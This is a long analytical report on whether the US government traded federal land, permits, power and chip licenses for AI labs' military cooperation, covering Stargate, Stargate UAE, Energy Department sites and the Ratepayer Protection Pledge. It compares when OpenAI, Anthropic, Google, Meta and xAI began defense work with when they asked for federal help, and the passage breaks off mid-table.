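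When OpenAI rents data centers, other companies need the government's help directly. Crusoe, Vantage and SB Energy apply for the permits, and Oracle or SoftBank owns much of the hardware. OpenAI still suffers if a landlord is late, so an official could try to trade a permit for its cooperation with the military. But the official would have to work through another company, or give the permit to one company and seek cooperation from another, which would be more awkward than dealing with a lab that owned its site.

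### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 Trump attended the unveiling of a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Power and land were easier to secure than other things the project needed. State-backed companies in the UAE plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes this joint planning as the country's real advantage over the United States.

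The hard part of the Abu Dhabi project was getting the chips. The most advanced training chips come from Nvidia, and the US government required a license to send them to the UAE. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Crusoe could have built the Abilene site without Trump's involvement. G42 could also have put up the buildings in Abu Dhabi, but they would have stood empty if the US government had refused to license the chips.

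With that much power, the government asked for a lot. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- The UAE would take strict measures to stop anyone diverting the technology.
- The two governments would work together on stronger checks on customers.
- Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use the computing power.
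- G42 would lead a group of companies investing in AI infrastructure, including in the United States.

These are security terms attached to help that the project couldn't do without. But they applied to the UAE and G42, and they governed access to the chips. The announcement contains no request that OpenAI give the American military anything.

A year later, in July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, moved the UAE into a group of more trusted countries. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's help against Iran and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign there. So the government publicly gave military cooperation as a reason for easier access to chips. But the cooperation came from a country rather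 than an AI lab, and BIS presented it as grounds for trust, without saying that anyone had agreed to it in return for chips.

The same rule let eight American companies send advanced chips to their UAE operations without a license: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic isn't on the list, which looks suspicious because it had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier that year. But Anthropic gets much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which are both approved, and it may have had no plans to run its own chips in the UAE. Any company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. A rejected application would be real evidence of punishment, but there is no sign that Anthropic applied.

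BIS set stricter terms for the Emirati companies. The approval for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 expires after nine months, on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again, and the rule doesn't define what becoming American involves. The expiry gives Washington a chance to make further demands.

BIS also promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, one of the original investors in the American Stargate. MGX has also invested in Anthropic and xAI, and it belongs to a government that the United States was treating as a close military partner, so the promise was not necessarily a reward for backing a project Trump favored.

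The partners expected the first 200 MW to start running before the end of 2026. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. The National cites a Reuters report that the UAE is now redesigning the 5 GW campus as a network of smaller sites, with air defenses and some facilities underground.

### Altman's thanks and Musk's attack

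In 2016 Altman wrote on his blog that Trump was an unprecedented threat to America. At the ceremony he told the president that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you", and the next day he posted on X that watching Trump more closely had changed his view of him. He may have meant it, but as head of OpenAI he had an obvious reason to write it that week even if he didn't.

Elon Musk expressed doubts within hours of the announcement, as *Elon Musk doubts $500 billion AI venture touted by Donald Trump* reports. He wrote on X that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the site in Texas.

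Musk was partly right, since OpenAI struggled to finance its own campuses and had to rely on its partners' credit. But he wasn't a neutral critic, because he owned xAI, a direct competitor, and was challenging OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. He had also just taken charge of Trump's Department of Government Efficiency.

This gave Altman a reason to court the president that was unrelated to electricity. If a rival in the government wants to hurt a company, it helps if the president has publicly called the company's project a very big thing. Altman's flattery is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI cared about Trump's favor, but much weaker evidence of why it wanted it.

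### Was Stargate a bargain?

Several facts could support the view that Stargate was itself a deal between OpenAI and the government. Trump promised help with power at the same event where the executives praised him. In its statement that day, OpenAI offered a capability for national security. The same month, it agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at the Los Alamos laboratory, and it later worked for the Pentagon.

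Trump also had no objection to trading permits for favors. Minutes after introducing Stargate, he was asked about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that needed federal approval to keep operating in the United States. He suggested that a buyer give the government half of the company in exchange for the permit. Ellison, standing beside him, agreed that it sounded like a good deal. This exchange is the best evidence for the bargain reading, because it shows how Trump thought about permits on the day he introduced Stargate.

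It also counts against that reading. Trump told reporters about the TikTok trade, so he would probably have boasted about a similar one with OpenAI. He wanted ownership in the TikTok trade, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (2026) reported a new offer from OpenAI to the government in July 2026 that was also for a stake. If OpenAI was trying to win federal favor, shares may have been a more attractive offer than defense work.

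The lack of written security terms is only weak evidence against a deal, since Altman and Trump could have reached an unwritten understanding. The lack of federal help is stronger evidence. A federal loan, lease or permit normally leaves a public record, and after nearly two years the records for the first seven sites mostly involve state agencies and private lenders. If OpenAI did trade its cooperation for power, land or permits at those sites, it got very little in return.

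OpenAI seems to have wanted the government as a customer whether or not it got federal help. Six months after the White House refused a backstop in November 2025, the company was asking Congress to buy more computing power for the military and intelligence agencies. The ceremony is also consistent with anticipatory cooperation, in which OpenAI cooperated in the hope of help that never came, but in that case it should have lost some of its enthusiasm for defense work after the refusal.

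The January 2025 ceremony can be explained without any of this. Trump got to announce $500 billion of investment on his first full day in office, much of it planned before he was elected. OpenAI got the president's public support while Musk was trying to undermine the company.

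## Who has received federal land since 2025, and what was asked in return?

Federal sites have gone mostly to developers, the companies that build data centers and rent them out. No frontier lab is known to have leased land directly from the government. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it agreed to rent a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company. SB Energy had leased part of the land from the Energy Department that spring. The commitments officials openly sought from these companies had more to do with household electricity bills than with the military.

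### From 16 candidate sites to three developers

The Energy Department named 16 candidate sites in April 2025 and chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, a closed uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. It invited bids for the four sites in September and October.

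The Department of Energy offered bidders the land "as is, where is", according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, and a winner would have to build, run and eventually dismantle the project and arrange its own grid connection. In Idaho, the law firm Hogan Lovells reported, the department wouldn't share its electricity network, its water rights or a fiber-optic connection.

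The department did offer faster permitting. After a meeting with bidders, Hogan Lovells expected the department to use categorical exclusions from environmental review liberally. Perkins Coie was less hopeful because it saw no substantial exemptions from federal permitting in the solicitations, and called the extent of fast-tracking a "critical unanswered question".

Two of the four sites have produced nothing so far. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Department of Energy expected to choose developers for Idaho by December 19, 2025, but the department doesn't appear to have named any. By late August 2026, the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

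In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final award. Amentum's group, which includes DC BLOX, a company that runs data centers across the Southeast, plans a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation, starting with gas and adding nuclear power later.

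Nine days later the department announced the developers for Paducah. The investment firm Brookfield will build and operate a 1.8 GW campus, and the power company NextEra will supply it from 2 GW of new gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a private investment of more than $100 billion and an expected completion date of 2031. Kentucky's utility commission still had to approve the electricity contract. Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP.

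The first site to get a developer was Portsmouth, another closed uranium plant, in Pike County, Ohio, which wasn't one of the four. On March 20, 2026, the department announced that SB Energy would build a 10 GW data center there. This was the biggest award of federal land to date, and it was partly a product of trade policy. Japan had promised the United States $550 billion of investment in a trade deal, and $33.3 billion of it would pay for 9.2 GW of gas plants to supply the campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

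| Site | Planned size and power | Money announced | Developer and status | AI tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW; at least 9.2 GW of new gas | $33.3 billion for gas plants, $4.2 billion for power lines | SB Energy; lease announced March 2026 | OpenAI, since August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW; 2 GW of gas plus batteries | Over $100 billion | Brookfield and NextEra, chosen by July 2026 | Under discussion in July |
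| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW; about 2 GW of gas, then nuclear | No total announced | Amentum; negotiating a lease since July 2026 | None named |
| Idaho National Laboratory | No minimum; nuclear and geothermal preferred | Developers pay all costs | No known award | None |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | No set size; nuclear and geothermal encouraged | Developers pay all costs | Department not accepting proposals in August 2026 | None |

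AI labs could have bid for the land, and Google and Meta sent people to the December 2025 meeting for bidders at Savannah River, as did Microsoft and Oracle. But the Department of Energy's criteria suited companies with money and building experience. At Oak Ridge, it ranked the financial return to the government and the bidder's finances above the project itself, according to the procurement website Sweetspot's summary of the department's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*. An agency that wanted access to frontier models in return for land would have had little reason to choose an investment firm or an engineering contractor, since neither has a frontier model to offer.

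### OpenAI's campus at Portsmouth

OpenAI leased the Ohio campus on August 17, 2026, five months after SB Energy announced it. The 20-year lease is for about 8 GW of computing capacity (OpenAI, 2026). The 10 GW figure presumably includes cooling and the buildings' other needs. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, partly on private land and partly on land the Energy Department controls. The first phase covers 189 acres of the federal site, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

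The department leased its land to a company affiliated with SB Energy, and OpenAI's lease is with SB Energy, not the department. OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available, so if a federal permit is late, SB Energy loses rent and OpenAI waits longer for the capacity.

OpenAI and SB Energy have closer ties than an ordinary landlord and tenant. OpenAI invested in SB Energy two months before the department announced the land deal, so it stood to gain from the March award even if nobody had yet decided who would use the campus.

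Most of the financial help came from Nvidia, which will supply the chips. Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and supporting the credit behind the first 4.25 GW. According to Deutscher, it has also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the space, and to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy then has to sell the site for less than its value. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, in effect gave OpenAI's project a backstop nine months after the White House refused to provide one.

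The government's main contributions were land and coordination. In June 2026 the Permitting Council (2026), a federal body that tracks permits for large projects, accepted the campus into the FAST-41 program as the first project in its advanced computing category. This gave OpenAI's landlord early access to permitting help that the AI Action Plan had proposed for the whole industry.

OpenAI will depend on Washington more than it did when it signed. The first 800 MW, about a tenth of the total, should be ready in 2028 and will mostly use power equipment that the local utility, AEP Ohio, already has. The rest needs new gas plants and power lines, and the Department of Energy (2026) also mentions a new interstate gas pipeline, which only FERC can approve. If OpenAI wanted to stay on good terms with federal officials to get its power, it would have more reason now than in 2025.

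It is hard to see the lease as the cause of OpenAI's defense work, because the work began first. The company was working with Los Alamos by January 2025 and for the Pentagon by November 2025, nine months before it leased the campus. OpenAI may have hoped for land all along, but its May 2025 letter to the Energy Department left open whether it wanted a federal site.

The lease could also be a reward for earlier cooperation, but the department gave the site to SB Energy, and no official is known to have told SB Energy whom to rent it to. OpenAI was also the obvious tenant for commercial reasons, because SoftBank was its Stargate partner and one of its investors, and few other companies could plausibly use 8 GW.

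### Military bases and Interior Department land

The Air Force and the Army have offered land on their bases since October 2025, and the Army hopes to receive computing power for military use in return. But the companies the Army has chosen so far, Carlyle and CyrusOne, are also developers, so its terms don't bind any frontier lab.

Developers have also proposed data centers on land that the Interior Department manages, and Trump's July 2025 order told the department to offer suitable sites. Federal land may be very valuable to a developer that a local government has turned down, as happened in Boulder City, Nevada, and officials could ask for a lot in return. But the administration has publicly justified using federal land as a way to get cheap power and win the AI race, and it has not said that it is offering these sites in exchange for defense work.

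### National security in the solicitations

A condition like Biden's unused clause on access to models would most likely appear in a solicitation or a lease. The Energy Department's solicitations do mention national security in several places:

| Site | Where national security comes in | What a tenant would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | The goals include supporting the department's work in "science, energy and/or national security" | Nothing specific; bidders may offer computing power |
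| Oak Ridge | Limits on foreign ownership; the government can end the lease in a national emergency | Disclose foreign connections and follow security rules |
| Savannah River | A review of foreign influence | Pass the review; the data center is mainly for commercial AI |
| Paducah | A review of foreign influence; background material mentions "national defense initiatives" | Pass the review |
| Portsmouth | The data center "could have dedicated support" for research, including on national security | No duty announced |

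The Idaho wording comes closest to a request for defense work, but the "and/or" means a bidder can satisfy it with an energy project. McDonald and colleagues describe computing for the government as something applicants "may discuss". At Savannah River, the landlord is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal. It wanted installations "primarily for commercial AI workloads", according to Sweetspot's summary of NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, although a military condition would have been least surprising there. People working in a tenant's buildings wouldn't need security clearances.

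The reference to defense at Paducah is harder to interpret. In material for a December 2025 meeting with bidders, officials described the site as ready to support "new federal strategic and national defense initiatives requiring data center development". The Department of Energy may have hoped for a military customer, or this may be the usual language of an administration that calls AI itself a national security priority. Sweetspot's summary of the department's *COMMERCIAL AI & ENERGY GENERATION INFRASTRUCTURE PROGRAM REQUEST FOR OFFER* lists four equally weighted criteria for judging bids: the project's chances of success, the bidder's experience, its financing, and its plans for regulation and siting. None of them gave credit for defense work.

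The checks on foreign influence are security conditions, but they protect the site from outsiders. A company could pass them and still refuse every Pentagon contract. They also make the Portsmouth award to SB Energy look slightly odd, because the department wanted bidders with majority American ownership at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. SB Energy belongs to a Japanese group and might have had trouble meeting that rule, depending on how the department counted its other investors. Portsmouth was outside those three competitions, and Japanese money was one of the project's attractions.

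The draft lease for Oak Ridge gives the government a different kind of leverage over a tenant, because the government could end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changed. Suppose Halden, the invented company with the airfield, has spent $40 billion on a campus under such a lease, and an official asks it to let the Air Force use its model. The lease doesn't oblige Halden to agree. But its executives know that the government can take back the land in circumstances that the president has some power to declare, and they might agree without asking whether anyone would do it. A lease with no military condition could therefore still produce anticipatory cooperation. The example remains hypothetical at Oak Ridge because nobody has signed a lease there.

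Perkins Coie found that none of the four solicitations included a purchase of goods or services by the Department of Energy, although it thought a later relationship between the data centers and the nearby national laboratories was an intriguing possibility. In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, described the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease" and a chance for companies to anchor a partnership with the laboratories. Companies could have taken this as a hint to offer such a partnership, but his remarks concerned science rather than national security, and the department never took up the bids.

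Solicitations are better evidence than press releases because bidders' lawyers rely on them, but a signed lease can contain terms that the solicitation didn't. Portsmouth matters most because it has the only signed lease backed by a frontier lab, but that lease wasn't awarded through any of the four published competitions. The department's announcements describe SB Energy's promises on power, cleanup and community spending in some detail, but mention national security only as one kind of research that the data center might support, alongside fusion and quantum computing.

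### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The administration was much more direct about electricity. On March 4, 2026, Trump hosted technology companies at the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The first seven signers were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. The administration expanded the pledge in July.

To see what the pledge is for, suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a power plant and transmission lines for Halden's campus, expecting Halden to repay the money over 20 years. Halden closes the campus after five years, having repaid a quarter. The utility still has $1.5 billion to recover, and state regulators may let it raise other customers' rates to do so. If it has a million other customers, each could end up paying $1,500.

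The Energy Department's fact sheet on Portsmouth applies the pledge's five commitments to SB Energy's project:

- **New power:** SB Energy will build new gas plants, and it and AEP Ohio will invest in the grid.
- **Power lines:** SB Energy will pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations.
- **Payment regardless of use:** The project will have its own electricity rates, so that it covers the cost of the plants and lines whether or not it uses them.
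- **Local jobs:** The project will hire and train workers in the area.
- **Emergencies:** The data center will cut its consumption or supply backup power when the grid is in trouble.

The third commitment applies if Halden leaves early. It would be less useful if Halden went bankrupt and couldn't keep paying, so the utility would need a deposit or a guarantee from someone richer. Nvidia's reported guarantee at Portsmouth protects SB Energy against losing its tenant. It would help Ohio's households only indirectly, by making SB Energy less likely to fail.

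The pledge is voluntary, so its promises become binding only if a state regulator or a contract makes them so. In March the department wrote that SB Energy and AEP "will agree" to a special rate structure at Portsmouth, so they had apparently not yet agreed to it.

Officials also promised that these projects would send spare electricity to the grid and lower other people's bills, which is more plausible at some sites than at others. At Savannah River, about 2 GW of generation for a 1 GW data center would leave about 1 GW to spare. At Paducah, NextEra's gas plants exceed the campus's needs by 0.2 GW, and its batteries can store electricity for later but can't generate any. At Portsmouth, SB Energy plans 10 GW of generation for a 10 GW data center, so once the campus is full, there may be little left over except when it reduces its own use.

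The pledge is expensive for a lab but not a serious burden. The power lines at Portsmouth will cost $420 million for each gigawatt of data center. A month's delay costs a gigawatt campus about $450 million (scaled up from the figures of Phillips-Robins and colleagues), so paying for the lines would be worthwhile if it brought the campus online a month sooner. The gas plants cost far more, but their owner can sell the electricity. Companies had good reason to make most of these promises anyway, because paying for their own power was often the fastest way to get it.

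The government was worried about local electricity bills before there was a pledge. FedScoop's *Energy seeks proposals for AI data centers at Oak Ridge* reported that the September 2025 solicitation for Oak Ridge had an appendix on harmful effects, including higher electricity costs for nearby residents. By the following spring, the problem had become a political threat. Days before Trump's officials went to Pike County, residents of rural Ohio filed a petition for a vote on a constitutional ban on very large data centers, according to AP. The pledge gave the administration, which wanted more data centers, an answer for those voters.

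### Cleanup money and jobs

SB Energy also agreed to help pay for a faster cleanup at Portsmouth, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. Nobody has published the amount, so it is unclear whether the contribution is a large part of the price or only a token one. The government could save a lot of money, since the department expects the cleanup at Paducah, a similar plant, to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065.

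A tenant that pays for cleanup gives its landlord something of obvious value, which makes this an ordinary exchange. The department named the cleanup in its first press release, which shows that it was willing to announce what it got for its land.

The companies' other commitments were to local communities. SB Energy promised $40 million for the area around Portsmouth. When OpenAI signed its lease, it promised another $40 million, along with up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its programming tool, for Ohio's college students. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value, since students will leave some unused and OpenAI pays only the cost of running the model. Even with the credits counted at face value, the package totals at most $164 million, which is less than the cost of delaying a single gigawatt by two weeks.

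Every announcement mentions jobs, though data centers employ few people once they are built. Paducah's $100 billion should produce about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million. Much of the money won't stay in Kentucky. A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that about 30 percent would go on construction and power, and the rest on servers, chips and other equipment. At Portsmouth, the department promised more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years. OpenAI later promised 35,000 over six years and did not explain the difference.

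Politicians still valued these numbers. In the department's Paducah announcement, Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had personally pressed Energy Secretary Chris Wright to make the project happen. Wright's statement there opened with a sentence the department had already used for him at Portsmouth, in which he said federal land would "add power generation, create jobs, and ensure the United States wins the AI race", and he did not mention the military either time.

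### The Genesis Mission agreements

The Energy Department's agreements with the AI labs themselves were for research. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science by combining AI with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The Genesis Mission's aims include national security, energy and basic science. In the winter of 2025–26, the National Nuclear Security Administration asked companies and universities how advanced AI could help it develop nuclear weapons and prevent their spread, and described this as part of a long-term Genesis program. A lab that joined the mission wasn't necessarily agreeing to that work, since it could contribute to fusion research or materials science instead.

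Here the department was landlord and research partner at once, so an exchange would have been easy to arrange. An official could have told a lab that its application for land would go better if it joined. The two sets of companies hardly overlap, however:

| Company | Genesis agreement, December 2025 | Energy Department site |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Rents from SB Energy at Portsmouth |
| Anthropic | Yes | None known |
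| Google | Yes | None known |
| xAI | Yes | None known |
| SB Energy | No | Portsmouth |
| Brookfield and NextEra | No | Paducah |
| Amentum | No | Savannah River, in negotiation |

Three labs joined the program without getting land, and the land went to developers that did not join, so the agreements do not appear to have been a condition for getting a site. A lab might still have signed in the hope of a site or some other favor later. It might also have wanted access to some of the country's best scientists and a chance to show that its models could do real research, both of which the program offered. All the labs had that reason, whether or not they needed federal land, so it better explains why companies in such different positions signed in the same month.

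### Military cooperation or cover on electricity bills?

The public record suggests that the government's requests in return for land centered on electricity bills. The department tied all three of its 2026 site announcements to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and described in detail what SB Energy would pay for. It announced no promise by a developer or a lab to work for the military. In 2025, the administration had dropped Biden's clause on access to models and mostly asked for money and power plants instead.

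Press releases are a biased sample. Officials write them for voters, who care more about their bills than about the Pentagon's software, and an official who had made a quiet deal for military access wouldn't announce it publicly. The solicitations are better evidence because the department wrote them for companies deciding whether to spend billions. It told those companies that it cared about financing, speed, experience and foreign ownership. If military cooperation had been important for winning a site, a serious bidder would have needed to know.

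The department may also have seen no need for such a condition. By the time it awarded any land, the leading labs had already signed Genesis agreements and OpenAI was working for the Pentagon. If so, the land wasn't what led the labs to cooperate.

Signing the pledge wasn't strictly a condition of getting federal land either. Google, Meta and xAI signed it without getting an Energy Department site, and SB Energy accepted its terms at Portsmouth without being one of the first seven signers. The pledge was closer to a commitment from the whole industry in return for the administration's continued support for data centers as voters turned against them. It gave Trump political cover, but the companies will also pay for real power lines. It also gave labs a public way to please the White House in March 2026 that did not involve the military.

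## Did the labs that most needed help turn to defense work first?

The labs that most needed federal help did not, on the whole, turn to defense work first. OpenAI asked Washington for the most and was among the first labs to open itself to military work. But Anthropic was about as early, and it rented its computing from cloud companies. xAI had the most to fear from federal regulators and moved last. Anthropic was also serving intelligence agencies months before its first known request for power or land. It is less clear which came first for OpenAI, because that depends on whether a plan Sam Altman was promoting in early 2024 counts as a request.

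### Defense work and requests, by date

| Date | Lab | Step toward defense or intelligence work | Request for federal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | Starts seeking security approvals for government use | |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | | Altman starts pitching chip factories and data centers worldwide |
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | Drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | | Altman seeks US approval for the chip venture |
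| June 2024 | Anthropic | Offers Claude to intelligence agencies through Amazon | |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Adds a former director of the National Security Agency to its board | |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | | Attend the White House meeting on data centers; OpenAI pitches 5 GW campuses |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to defense agencies and contractors | |
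| November 4 and 13, 2024 | OpenAI | | Asks for grants and faster permits; publishes its blueprint |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic | Announces a defense partnership with Palantir and Amazon | |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI | Joins Anduril to work on drone defense | |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Agrees to put models on a Los Alamos supercomputer | Launches Stargate with Trump, who promises help with power |
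| February 4, 2025 | Google | Drops its pledges on weapons and surveillance | |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | | Ask for power and permits in the AI Action Plan submissions |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Announces Claude Gov, its models for classified work | |
| July 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Pentagon announces contracts worth up to $200 million each | |
| July 21, 2025 | Anthropic | | Asks for federal land and help with power lines |
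| Fall 2025 | Anthropic | Negotiates to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform | |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI | | Asks for tax credits, loans and grants |

The last column contains only requests that became public. A company can ask for things privately, so the real requests may have started earlier.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later dispute with the Pentagon. It formed partnerships with cloud providers and applied for authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. In June 2024 Anthropic put two Claude models in Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies. It also wrote exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, for example to uncover sabotage campaigns or warn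 of military activity. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations.

That November, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude through Palantir, a data company that mainly serves governments and the military. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reports that Claude would run on one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, which Amazon hosts. Also in 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to work with the Energy Department on testing a model in a Top Secret environment, according to its complaint.

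Anthropic offered Claude to the intelligence agencies in June 2024. Its first known written request for federal help with power came nine months later, in March 2025. Dario Amodei may have asked for something at the White House meeting in September 2024, but that was also after the offer.

Anthropic had a motive to date its cooperation early, since it wrote the complaint to show that the government was punishing a loyal partner. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic says it has supported "American warfighters since June 2024", whereas its announcement that month was about intelligence and civilian agencies. But that announcement was made at the time, so the order of events doesn't depend on anything Anthropic wrote during the dispute.

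Anthropic could still have been cooperating in the hope of help later. That would have taken unusual foresight in 2023, though, and Amazon and Google would have had to find most of the electricity.

### OpenAI's two possible starting dates

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses on January 10, 2024, without announcing it. After The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's models to develop weapons.

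OpenAI then brought in people with national security experience and partnered with companies that sell to the government. Katrina Mulligan, who had spent a decade in national security, became its first national security hire in early 2024 (Understanding AI, *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined the board in June (Lovelace, 2025). By October, OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). In December, it agreed to train models on drone-threat data from Anduril, a defense company, so that the military could detect and respond to attacks in real time (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*).

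OpenAI's first known request for power, land or permits for American data centers came in September 2024, eight months after the policy change. Data Center Knowledge's *White House Launches AI Data Center Task Force with Industry Experts* (2024) reports that company executives had by then been meeting officials "for months" about the building program, so the first request probably came in the spring or summer, which would still be after the policy change.

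The answer may change if Altman's earlier plan counts. In late 2023 he began promoting a multitrillion-dollar program of chip factories and data centers to investors in the United Arab Emirates, chip makers in Asia and officials in Washington, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer republished as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). By February 2024 he had met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and told some possible partners that he couldn't go ahead without Washington's approval, according to a Bloomberg story on TechCentral. In a statement to Bloomberg, OpenAI mentioned energy and data centers as well as chips.

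There is a good case for counting this plan, since S&P Global treats it as a forerunner of Stargate. If it counts, almost all of OpenAI's defense work came after its first request to the government, but it is unclear whether the policy change did too. The Times article dates the start of the campaign to late 2023 but doesn't date the first meeting in Washington. In February, Bloomberg described Altman as "now trying" to win over officials after several weeks of talks with investors and partners. He may have approached the government shortly before or after January 10, when OpenAI dropped the ban. Either way, he was already working on a plan that would need federal approval by that date.

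But he needed a different kind of help from Washington, which could have blocked the foreign investment, refused to license advanced chips for the Middle East, or objected to the venture on antitrust grounds. Some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that building in the UAE would give China a back door to important technology. A company facing those suspicions has a strong reason to look trustworthy on national security, and hiring a former NSA director is an obvious way to do it. The early plan therefore makes anticipatory cooperation more plausible for OpenAI, though the favor it needed was permission to use foreign money and build abroad, rather than domestic help such as a grid connection in Texas.

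Nine people close to the discussions also told the Times that OpenAI had a new strategy of courting the government by first helping to build data centers in the United States. OpenAI hired two people from the Commerce Department who had worked on the Chips Act. The article doesn't mention defense work as part of the strategy. The sources spoke anonymously and had no obvious reason to hide a defense component, but they may not have known of one, or the reporters may not have asked.

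OpenAI's requests and its defense work came closest together that autumn. On October 24, OpenAI (2024) welcomed Biden's national security memorandum, agreed that the country needed more power generation and data centers, and wrote that the new rules could allow it to do more national security work. Eleven days later it asked the Commerce Department for grants, and a month after that it announced the partnership with Anduril. The overlap may not show a link between the two, because the memorandum covered both subjects and any company responding to it would probably have discussed both.

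### Google, Meta and xAI

Google changed its AI principles in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version no longer ruled out weapons designed to hurt people or surveillance that violated international norms. In *Responsible AI*, Google cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democratic governments and companies should work together. Google had already raised the subject of power five months earlier, when its president, Ruth Porat, attended the White House meeting and called strong energy infrastructure crucial to American leadership in AI.

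But Google's military work began long before either event. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. When the company won its Pentagon award in July 2025, Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal business, said it built on a "long-standing collaboration". The change of principles removed a limit on this existing relationship.

Meta is not known to have asked for federal help with power, land or permits before it opened Llama to the military. Its usage policy had forbidden military projects until then, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) noted. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. He mainly argued that the world would settle on an open-source standard for AI and that it should be American rather than Chinese.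 Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also linked the decision to that contest. If Meta wanted a favor from Washington, it was more likely the freedom to keep releasing its models than a building permit.

xAI's first known defense work was its July 2025 contract from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. CDAO (2025) announced awards to xAI and three other labs together. The $200 million was a ceiling, so the Pentagon could end up paying any of them much less. There is no known xAI request for federal help with power before the contract.

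### Ranking the labs by need

A lab that builds its own campus has to solve its own power and permit problems, while a lab that rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft leaves most of them to the cloud company. A lab inside a large technology company can use sites its parent already owns and staff who have built data centers for years.

| Lab | Source of computing, 2024–25 | Need for federal help (1 = most) | First known opening to defense or intelligence work since 2024 | Order |
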